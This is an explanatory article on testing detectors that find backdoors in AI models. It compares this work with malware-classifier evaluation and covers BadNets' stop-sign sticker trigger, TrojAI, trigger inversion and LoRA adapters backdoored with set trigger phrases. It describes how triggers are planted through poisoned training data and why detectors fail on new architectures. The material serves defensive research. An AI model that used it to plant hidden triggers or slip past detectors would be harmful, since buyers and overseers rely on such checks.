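# Testing backdoor detectors on new kinds of AI model: lessons from malware detection

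## What backdoor detectors do and how they are scored

A backdoor detector takes a whole trained AI model and returns a verdict, or a score, on whether the model contains a backdoor. A backdoor (many papers write "trojan") is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so the usual accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor.

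Researchers score a detector by running it on a population of models, some backdoored and some clean, and counting how often it classifies them correctly. A high score on one population may not carry over to another. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained on models with certain architectures (the kinds of layer in a neural network and how they connect) did much worse on models with other architectures. NIST, the US government's standards institute, ran a public leaderboard for detectors and warned on it that the scores hold for the specific dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

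Malware researchers ran into this problem earlier. Their classifiers scored far lower on later samples and new malware families than in the first evaluations, and researchers took years to work out which testing practices had inflated the early scores.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of some images to its training set with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, labelled the stop signs in these copies as speed-limit signs, and then trained the network in the ordinary way.

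The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without the poisoned images. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

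The yellow square is the trigger. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model shows the planted behaviour. The small gap in clean accuracy matters just as much, because a customer's acceptance test would detect only that gap. When Gu and colleagues replaced the yellow square with a picture of a flower, the backdoored network scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly better than the network without a backdoor.

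### The buyer who has only the model

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-back images. Other customers download a trained model and adapt it. The best AIs cost so much to train that "you often buy them pretrained from third parties", according to Kiran Karra, an engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that worked on backdoor detection for the US government.

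A buyer in this position does not have the training data, so they cannot search it for stickered signs, and they do not know what the trigger looks like. They have only the model itself and perhaps a small set of clean examples. Some buyers have "white-box" access, which means they can inspect the model's internal numbers. Others have "black-box" access, which means they can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

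IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built its TrojAI programme around this buyer. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 23, 2026), IARPA announced TrojAI to researchers in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover repairing backdoored models as well as detecting them. *Identifying Trojans in AI* (GCN, 2019) names the Army Research Office alongside IARPA at the outset. Four research teams, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, built detectors. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, and Johns Hopkins APL, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories also worked on testing.

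### Detectors that learn from example models

One way to build a detector is to train a classifier on many models already known to be backdoored or clean. The classifier needs a short list of features from each model, which may contain millions of numbers, so most of the design work is choosing those features.

The simplest choice is to use statistics of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The ICSI detector that Reese and colleagues describe computes the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights in each layer, adds some measures from linear algebra, and passes them all to a standard classifier such as a random forest. It never runs the suspect model on any input. A backdoor should leave a trace in the weights. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, the network's last layer must map a much wider range of internal patterns to that class than to the others.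 A team at UC San Diego found that the row of the last layer for that class accumulates positive weights, so summing each row can reveal the target class. The trace is fainter in larger models, because an attacker's changes can be spread thinly over many weights.

Other detectors use the model's answers to chosen inputs. One is MNTD, introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Its main component is a meta-classifier, a detector trained on many clean and backdoored models.

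1. The defender trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect model, using a small clean dataset.
2. For each backdoored model the defender draws a trigger at random. An image *x* becomes *x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − *α*)·*t* + *α*·*x*), where the mask *m* fixes the trigger's shape and place, *t* is its pattern and *α* its transparency. A small mask with *α* = 0 gives a solid sticker. A mask over the whole image with *α* = 0.9 gives a faint overlay.
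3. Every model receives the same ten inputs. For a task with ten classes, each input yields ten output values, so 100 numbers now stand for the model.
4. A small neural network learns to turn those 100 numbers into a score. During this training the ten inputs change too, in whatever direction best separates clean from backdoored models.
5. The defender sends the ten finished inputs to the suspect model and reads off the score.

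*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also feeds a fixed set of optimised patterns to the suspect network. Both methods are quick after training, and the final check needs only black-box access. Their weakness is that a model's outputs depend on its architecture as well as on any backdoor. When Yang and colleagues plotted the outputs of different architectures for the same queries, the architectures fell into separate regions. If a suspect model falls in a region that none of the training models occupied, the meta-classifier has no relevant examples for judging it.

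In backdoor detection, each sample is a whole model. A test set of 100 samples requires training or fine-tuning 100 models, planting the backdoors and checking that they work. Xu and colleagues could train thousands because their models were small. They also got good results on two image tasks using only 128 clean and 128 backdoored models to train their detector. Sets of this size are still tiny by the standards of malware research, where samples are existing files that a laboratory can collect by the hundred thousand. In a test with 50 backdoored models, changing the verdict on one of them moves the detection rate by two percentage points.

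### Detectors that search for a trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that acts like a backdoor trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known version. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a clean network to label any picture "speed limit" should take a large change to the picture, while a backdoored network should need only a small one, such as an added sticker.

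For each output label, the procedure uses optimisation to search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class. The resulting patch is the candidate trigger for that label. The procedure then compares the sizes of the candidates and looks for one that is far smaller than the rest.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the arithmetic for the last step. Suppose a model has five labels and the smallest patches cover 10, 80, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 90. The distances from the median are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and the median of those distances is 10. The anomaly index is the smallest patch's distance from the median, divided by the product of the median distance and a normalising constant, 1.4826. Here it is 80 / 14.826, or about 5.4. An index above five is a strong hint that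 the label with the smallest patch is the target of a backdoor.

Inversion gives the buyer a candidate trigger to inspect, while a weight-based detector gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. It is slow, because the search runs label by label, and it usually needs white-box access. It also relies on assumptions about the attack; Neural Cleanse, for example, is designed for a small trigger and a minority of infected labels. Xu and colleagues give the counterexample of an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up, so no single label stands out. A method that looks for a compact patch is also poorly suited to finding a trigger that applies a colour filter to the whole image.

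The search can also flag a model that has no backdoor. If every cow in a network's training images stands on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of cows. A patch of grass then works much like a trigger, even though nobody inserted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", and report that false alarms were a major issue throughout the programme.

A detector that uses inversion still depends on the models used to develop it. TopoTrigger, one of SRI's detectors in TrojAI, reconstructs candidate triggers and then passes their shape, colour and effect to a neural network trained on labelled models. Even a simple comparison of trigger sizes needs a cut-off, which developers generally choose by testing it on models they have.

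### Malware classifiers and the random split

A machine-learning malware classifier is built much like a backdoor detector that learns from examples, but it classifies files instead of models. Its developers start with programs already labelled malicious or harmless. Software extracts features from each file, such as the system functions it calls, the text strings inside it or the permissions it requests. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new file, and the security product blocks the file if its score passes a threshold. Some neural networks use the file's raw bytes instead of hand-chosen features.

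A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or authorship, such as the many variants of one piece of ransomware whose authors alter it slightly for each campaign. Members of a family tend to have similar features.

To test a classifier, developers must hold back some files from training. They usually do this with a random split, which assigns each file to the training set or the test set by chance. Cross-validation repeats the process so that every file is used for testing once. With 1,000 files, for example, developers make ten random groups of 100, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until each group has been the test set, and average the ten results. This makes good use of scarce data and gives a more stable estimate than a single split.

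Neither method prevents variants of the same malware family from landing in both the training and test sets. If a family has 50 variants and the split is 80/20, about 40 will be in the training set and 10 in the test set, and the classifier can recognise the 10 by their resemblance to the 40. The resulting score is a fair estimate of performance on more files of the same kind, but a poor guide to performance on a family that appears next year. Randomly splitting a population of models likewise puts the same architectures, attacks and training recipes in both sets.

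### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Backdoor and malware researchers use the same measures to evaluate detectors. Suppose a detector examines 100 models, half of them backdoored, and flags every model whose score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives | 50 |
| Clean | 5 false positives | 45 true negatives | 50 |

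The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, here 5 of 50, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored, here 40 of 45, or about 89%. Precision depends heavily on the test's even mix of backdoored and clean models, and it would be lower where backdoors are rare.

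F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or about 0.84. It ignores true negatives, so adding a thousand clean models that the detector correctly passes would not change it.

Unlike these measures, AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, the backdoored model scores higher in eight, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

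AUC makes it easy to compare detectors, but a score means little without a description of the models tested. In tests by Xu and colleagues, MNTD averaged above 0.97, while Neural Cleanse, run on sticker-type triggers, scored 0.92 on networks that classify handwritten digits and 0.54, barely above chance, on networks that classify small colour photographs.

AUC also doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold will still work on a new architecture. If all six scores in the example were halved there, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector would go from flagging two of the three backdoored models to flagging none.

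TrojAI's organisers had to choose between these concerns. At first they ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues report that many early detectors sorted models reasonably well but produced badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent a lot of effort adjusting them to improve their score. The programme then switched to AUC, which put the emphasis on telling backdoored models from clean ones but made poor calibration harder to see. In one later round, the ICSI weight detector had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. A buyer who has to accept or refuse a single model needs a usable threshold as well as a good ranking.

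## How malware classifiers came to look better than they were

A random split puts relatives of the test malware into the training set. To measure how much this inflates a classifier's score, researchers ran the same classifiers on the same apps and changed only the split. The best-known experiments of this kind appeared in *TESSERACT* (2018), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. In an extended version of the paper, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used a larger collection covering five years. They counted some of their own earlier work among the studies with unrealistic tests.

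### One classifier, four scores

Kan and colleagues took 259,230 Android apps dated 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo, a public archive. They labelled the apps with VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each uploaded file. They counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three. About 10% of the apps were malware, close to most estimates for Android at the time.

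The tests covered two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Drebin turns an app into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features the app has. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network. Both used the 10,000 features that carried the most weight in the 2014 data.

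These are the F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and the test set:

| Split | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The last row is the realistic one, because a company can only train on apps that already exist. Drebin lost almost half its cross-validation score there, and DeepDrebin lost more than half.

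Malware families account for much of the inflation. Cross-validation gives the classifier training examples even from families that first appeared in 2017 or 2018, while a classifier that finished training in December 2014 was trained on none of them. Cross-validation also reveals more general facts about the future, such as which system functions the malware of 2018 tends to call.

The result in the second row falls in between for a similar reason. Some of its test apps are older than the training apps and probably belong to families that are already in the training data.

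Part of the gap between the first and last rows may be due to the size of the training set. Cross-validation trained each classifier on roughly 233,000 apps, while the 2014 data held only about 58,000. The experiment does not separate the effect of having fewer apps from that of having older ones. When Kan and colleagues instead retrained every month on all the apps up to that date, the average monthly F1 over the four years was about 0.8. Cross-validation therefore gave a fair idea of how well a constantly updated classifier would do, but not one left unchanged for four years.

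### Learning the source instead of the malware

The third row of the table involves a different fault. Researchers often get their malware from one collection and their harmless apps from another, and the two may cover different years. Each version of Android adds system functions that older malware could not have called. A classifier trained on old malware and recent harmless apps can therefore separate them by age, by checking for the newer functions.

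Drebin did worse here (0.30) than in the realistic test (0.47), and DeepDrebin did about the same. A shortcut of this kind raises the score only if the test set has the same quirk as the training set.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) produced both outcomes in one experiment in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They collected malware and harmless apps from Google Play and from a group of smaller app markets. When both classes came from Google Play, the classifier Drebin scored an F1 of 0.78. They then took the malware from one source and the harmless apps from the other, in both the training and test sets, and the score rose to 0.90. When they swapped the two sources in the test set only, it fell to 0.08, and four other classifiers also dropped below 0.1. The classifiers had learned to recognize which market an app came from, and after the swap the market indicated the wrong class.

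The smaller markets were also hard for a classifier that had not learned this shortcut. Drebin scored 0.27 on apps from the other markets when it was trained only on Google Play apps. This experiment did not put the apps in date order, so a change of source was enough to cause a drop as large as the one over four years in TESSERACT.

A population of AI models can have the same flaw. If a laboratory trains its clean models with one script and its backdoored models with another, a detector may learn to tell the scripts apart. It would then score very well on other models from that laboratory, whether or not it could find a backdoor.

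### Too much malware in the test

Kan and colleagues call the faults above "temporal bias". They call an unrealistic share of malware "spatial bias", which can inflate F1 even when the dates are in the right order.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of 1,000 apps are malware, it catches 80 malicious apps and raises 45 false alarms, so its precision is 64% and its F1 is about 0.71. If 90% are malware, it catches 720 and raises five false alarms. Its precision is now above 99% and its F1 is about 0.89, although it is no better at judging any single app.

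In the experiments, raising the malware share to 90% in both the training and test sets raised both classifiers' cross-validation F1 to 0.98. At that share, Drebin still scored 0.80 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Drebin's reported F1 on this one collection could therefore be 0.98 or 0.47, depending on the split and the malware share.

Only the test set has to contain the same share of malware as in real use. Developers often have good reason to train on a different mix. Training on more malware makes a classifier catch more of it but also raise more false alarms, which may be acceptable to someone who cares most about missed malware.

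### Three constraints and a score over time

Kan and colleagues turned these findings into three rules for splitting a dataset:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. In symbols, time(*s*ᵢ) < time(*s*ⱼ) for every *s*ᵢ in the training set and every *s*ⱼ in the test set.
2. Within each slot of the test period, such as a month, malware and harmless samples must come from the same dates. The same should hold in training, where a mismatch can teach the classifier irrelevant cues.
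3. The average share of malware in the test must be close to its estimated share in the wild, which was about 10% for these apps.

Earlier researchers had proposed the first rule, which concerns the order of dates. Kan and colleagues added the other two because a study can follow the first and still break both of them.

A test over several years produces a series of scores, which are awkward to compare. Kan and colleagues therefore proposed AUT, or area under time. They divide the test period into *N* equal slots, compute a measure *P* (usually F1) in each, join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath:

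AUT(*P*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*P*(*X*ₖ₊₁) + *P*(*X*ₖ)] / 2, with *k* running from 1 to *N* − 1

Here *P*(*X*ₖ) is the score in slot *k*, and dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's F1 over four months is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30. They add up to 1.50, and dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.50.

In the original TESSERACT experiments, deep learning had seemed to hold up better over time, but the longer test removed most of that advantage. Over the first 24 test months, DeepDrebin had a slightly higher AUT than Drebin, 0.64 against 0.61. Over all 48, DeepDrebin had 0.49 and Drebin 0.50. A classifier that scored exactly 0.5 every month would also have an AUT of 0.50, so AUT should be read alongside the monthly curve.

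The decline was also uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Within the fourth year it rose to 0.55 in one quarter and fell to 0.14 in the next, so a test that ended three months earlier would have made Drebin look better.

### Two datasets that follow the rules and still disagree

The three constraints were not enough. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets that follow them, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the years 2014 to 2018. Five classifiers all scored higher on APIGraph. Drebin's AUT, for instance, averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

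One difference was where the apps came from. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play, while about 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository, so a classifier could easily learn the shortcut described above. In Transcendent, about half of the malware had been on Google Play too.

APIGraph also labelled malware more strictly than Transcendent did. It counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, whereas Transcendent required four. A high threshold gives cleaner labels but removes the malware that antivirus products disagree about, which is probably harder to classify. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, the AUT of HCC, the strongest classifier they tested, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

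Even the dates are open to doubt. Kan and colleagues dated apps by the last change to their code, and checked about 25,000 of them against VirusTotal's records. But attackers can alter that date, and Android's newer development tools remove it by default. Old malware also keeps reappearing years after it was created, so an app's age may be a poor guide to when users encounter it. Windows files have similar problems. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) discarded about 10% of their samples because the date inside the file did not fit the date when VirusTotal first received it.

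Then there is luck. Chow and colleagues trained classifiers on one year of Transcendent and tested them on the next, and repeated this for four pairs of years:

| Classifier | 2014→2015 | 2015→2016 | 2016→2017 | 2017→2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

MalScan, which analyses the graph of function calls in an app, scored far below Drebin on three splits and above it on the fourth. A researcher who used only the fourth split would have reported MalScan as the better classifier. Chow and colleagues recommend running several splits and reporting the mean and spread of the AUT. Drebin had a mean of 0.72 and a spread of 0.06, while MalScan had a mean of 0.56 and a spread of 0.16.

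They found that 95% of existing Android datasets broke three or more of their recommendations. Some of the recommendations were new, so the makers of older datasets could hardly have followed them. But the faults also occur outside Android research. Arp and colleagues had already described ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), a review of a decade of security research. Kan and colleagues match four of these to the biases described in TESSERACT. Sampling bias and the neglect of base rates correspond to an unrealistic share of malware, while data snooping (learning from information that would not be available in real use) and spurious correlations correspond to the faults with dates.

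### New families or merely later ones

The later malware in a date-ordered test includes both new families and altered versions of old ones. The difference matters for backdoor detectors because a new architecture is more like a new family than a later version of an old one.

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, came close to isolating the first change. They trained classifiers on harmless programs and an equal number of samples from each of 670 Windows malware families. They then tested the classifiers on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families, collected during the same period. Some classifiers used static features, which come from the file itself, such as byte sequences and text strings. Others used dynamic features, which record what the program does when it runs, such as the files it opens and the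 processes it starts.

| Features | Recall, known families | Share detected, new families |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 0.815 |
| Dynamic | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.908 |

The static classifier was the best of the three on known families and the worst on new ones. The dynamic classifier did no worse on new families than on known ones. Dambra and colleagues explain that static features work rather like signatures, which identify known samples precisely, while behaviour carries over better from one family to another.

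The recall in the middle column covers harmless files as well as malware. Averaging over types of malware alone gives starting points of 0.967, 0.920 and 0.991, so the dynamic classifier loses about two points and the combined one about eight. The set of new families contained no harmless files, so it shows how much malware the classifiers missed, but not whether they would have raised more false alarms on unfamiliar harmless programs.

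The make-up of the training set also affected detection of new families, which improved as Dambra and colleagues added more families to the set. When they drew very unequal numbers of samples from the 670 families, detection of new families fell to 0.653, but the ordinary test did not reveal this, as static recall there was still 0.960. They attribute the fall to the families with few samples. However, the unequal set was also much smaller, with 4,821 malicious files and 16,611 harmless ones, and a classifier trained on relatively little malware tends to miss more of it.

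Yang and colleagues found that a model's outputs vary with its architecture, so behaviour, like weights, is not a stable guide for backdoor detectors. It would therefore be rash to conclude that detectors should look at behaviour and ignore weights.

Classifiers can also do worse on newer samples of the malware families they were trained on. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained two classifiers to identify the family of an Android sample, using samples from before a given year, and tested them only on later samples of the same families. Both did substantially worse than in random five-fold tests. Identifying a family is harder than telling malware from harmless apps, so the drop may not be the same size for classifiers that only detect malware. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found no significant drift within malware families, though it covered few families and used only static features.

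*Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) investigates why classifier performance declined on an Android dataset. Its abstract, as given in King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023), attributes most of the drop to the rise of two malware families. If that is typical, the average score in a date-ordered test depends heavily on which few families become common. Listing results by family would show this dependence, which a single F1 score hides.

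### How large the drop is elsewhere

The largest recent test on Android apps shows an even steeper decline than TESSERACT. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, with 1,380 malware families. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held back the last month of each year for a test within the period. These are the results for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees:

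| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The classifier's performance fell almost entirely because it missed most of the new malware. It still recognised harmless apps, so a company that tracked only false alarms would have thought the product was improving.

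Between the second period and the third, the AUC rose slightly while the share of missed malware grew from half to nearly two thirds. The classifier had become slightly better at ranking malware above benign software, but its fixed threshold was now in the wrong place.

About 37% of LAMDA's apps are malware, well above the realistic share, so its F1 scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. The averages also hide large differences between years. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. *McNdroid* (2026) reports a similar pattern in classifiers trained on apps from 2013. They did far worse on all later years, but their scores were not always lowest on the most distant ones. The number of years since training is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar the samples are.

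The results also depend on the dataset. When Haque and colleagues applied a similar protocol to APIGraph, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 in the following year and then stayed at about 0.68 for the next four years.

One recent system, *Moirae* (2026), seems to avoid the decline. Its AI agents judge an app from its behaviour without any training on labelled malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison is fair only if the language model behind the agents had learned nothing about malware from the test years. A model trained on recent web text may well have learned about it, which would break the first constraint even though nobody trained the system on the test apps. The agents' recall also fell to about 77% in 2021, because some malware did nothing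 suspicious while the agents were observing it.

Windows and PDF malware appear to change more slowly. The first TESSERACT paper cautioned that its Android findings could not be generalised without experiments in other domains, and Kan and colleagues later ran two. They trained a classifier on three months of Windows programs from 2017 and tested it on the next 21 months. Its AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months. Most of the decline came after January 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 portion, so some of the decline may be unrelated to time. For PDF files, a classifier trained on four weeks of data had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest the stable PDF format as a reason, but concede that ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

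*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of short-term change. Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks, most of them Windows programs, trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The AUC was 0.997, so performance barely declined over those three months. The test may have been easier because they removed near-identical files only within each week, so close copies from different weeks could still appear in both the training and test sets.

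They then tested the classifier on 75 malware families that appeared only in the test period, using PR AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. It fell from 0.997 in the full test to 0.899, and they conclude that the classifier is clearly worse on new families. The figures don't support so firm a conclusion, because precision depends on the share of files that are malware, and the two tests had very different shares. Malware made up half of the files in the full test but under 1% in the new-family test, which had 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 harmless ones.

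PR AUC depends strongly on the mix of malicious and harmless files. Joyce and colleagues report that the classifier catches 94.5% of malware when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. With equal numbers of each, those rates give a precision of about 99%. With 2,709 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, they give about 2,560 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, a precision of 46%. PR AUC would therefore have fallen even if the new families had been as easy to detect as the old ones. Ordinary AUC does not depend on the mix, so it would have been the better measure for this comparison.

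Joyce and colleagues do give the ordinary AUC for another set of difficult files, 6,315 malicious ones that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first but that several recognised at least a month later. Against the harmless files from the main test, the AUC was 0.954. This means the classifier rated a harmless file as more likely to be malicious than a malicious one in 4.6% of pairs, compared with 0.3% in the main test. For PDF files, the AUC fell from 0.988 to 0.780. A date-ordered split would not have singled out these difficult files, because they came from the same 64 weeks as all the others.

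## Deciding what counts as a new model family

Malware researchers can sort their samples by date and treat the later ones as new. Backdoor evaluators have no such default, because a model may combine an unfamiliar architecture with a familiar attack, or the reverse, and a detector may work on one kind and fail on the other. The evaluator therefore has to write down what the test is meant to show before splitting the models into training and test sets.

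### Stating the claim

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families of language model. The detector examines LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a large language model to a task. It reduces each adapter to 20 numbers and passes them to a simple classifier.

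Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each family on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and tested it on 100 more adapters for the same base model. They did not test whether a detector developed on Llama and Qwen adapters also works on Gemma adapters. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as those in training ("cf" and "Important update:"), and the clean ones covered tasks that also appeared in training. The result supports only the claim that, given 500 labelled adapters for a base model, the method recognises known triggers in further adapters for that model. This could still be useful to a website that hosts thousands of adapters for a few popular models.

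Yang and colleagues define their claim more precisely. Their developer has several sets of labelled models, one for each known architecture, and looks for a detector *g* that makes the fewest errors on a target set whose architecture is in none of them:

minimise over *g*: E[ℓ(*g*(*m*), *b*)], for models *m* with true labels *b* in the target set

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong verdict and E is the average over the target set. Only the architecture has to be new. The developer is assumed to know roughly what kind of data the suspect model learned from, so a good score would not show that the detector works on a new task.

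A complete claim includes the models used in development, what changes in the test and what stays the same. An example is "The detector was developed on ResNets with sticker triggers, and it also finds sticker triggers in vision transformers trained for the same task."

### Seven ways a model can be new

| What is new | Closest malware counterpart | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A new malware family or file format | Partly: clean models change as well as backdoored ones |
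| Base model, from which others are fine-tuned | Code inherited from a common ancestor | Well, except that clean and backdoored models inherit from the same base |
| Task and training data | A different kind of app, or a different app market | Fairly well |
| Attack type | A new malicious technique | Well: only the backdoored models change |
| Training recipe, such as the number of steps or the use of an adapter | A new compiler or packer (a tool that compresses or encrypts a program) | Partly: a packer leaves the program's behaviour alone, but a recipe can strengthen or weaken a backdoor |
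| Team or code that produced the model | The collection a sample came from | Very well: both leave marks unrelated to malice |
| Release date | The date a sample first appeared | Poorly: the date matters only through other changes |

Members of a malware family share an origin and often a way of doing harm. In AI models, these two traits can vary independently, because an attacker can plant the same kind of backdoor in many base models, and models derived from a single base can carry different kinds. "New family" could therefore mean a new base model or a new kind of backdoor.

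A malware family also contains only malware, while every architecture includes clean models. As the classifiers that Haque and colleagues tested aged, they missed more malware but still recognised harmless apps. With a new architecture, even the clean models are unfamiliar to a detector, so it may raise more false alarms as well as miss more backdoors.

Product names are a poor guide to what has changed between models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a weight statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Its AUC was 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which has the same brand name but different weights. Another of Lelle's detectors, which examines an adapter's answers to test prompts, worked with the same threshold on both sizes and on a handful of Llama adapters.

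The training recipe can affect detection even when the base model stays the same. The language-model reviewer in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates from a summary of their weight changes, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

Evaluators also need a rule for when two architectures are the same. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat two models as having the same architecture if they have the same layers, connected in the same way, with weight arrays of the same sizes. The rule ignores a few arrays, such as those in the last layer, whose size depends on the number of classes. By this rule, an 18-layer ResNet and a 50-layer ResNet are different architectures, but they are still closely related. A claim about new architectures is therefore more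 convincing if the evaluator holds out all ResNets together.

### Models that share a base

Two models can have the same architecture but no common ancestor. The image models DINO and MAE both use the ViT-B/16 architecture, but their makers trained them separately. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) therefore places them in different "model trees", each made up of one original model and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or through other descendants.

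To test how much ancestry matters, Horwitz and colleagues trained two sets of 500 small image classifiers with the same architecture. The models in one set all started from a single network that the researchers had trained for one pass over other images, while each model in the other set started from its own random weights. Each model then learned 25 of 50 image classes, and a linear classifier predicted from the weights which 25 it had learned. The predictions were 84.4% accurate for models with a common ancestor and 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, for the rest.

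More training models helped only if they came from the same tree. In a related test, a classifier trained on 350 models from one tree reached 84.4% accuracy on that tree, compared with 72.4% for a classifier trained on 1,400 models from four trees. Dambra and colleagues found that adding malware families improved detection of new families. The two findings are compatible because Horwitz and colleagues measured accuracy on a tree included in the training data.

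That experiment did not involve backdoors, but Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern with a linear backdoor detector that takes a model's raw weights as input. In one TrojAI round, where all models of the same architecture were derived from a common reference model, the detector's AUC was between 0.96 and 1.0. On four sets of models that started from random weights, its AUC was 0.44, 0.54, 0.71 and 1.0.

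Much of the difference came from the order of the weights. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, and networks that start from different random weights end up with their units in different orders. When Huster and colleagues sorted each array of weights by value before training the detector, the four AUCs rose to between 0.87 and 1.0. Ancestry may not explain the whole gap, because the four sets came from a competition whose organisers designed the attacks to evade detection.

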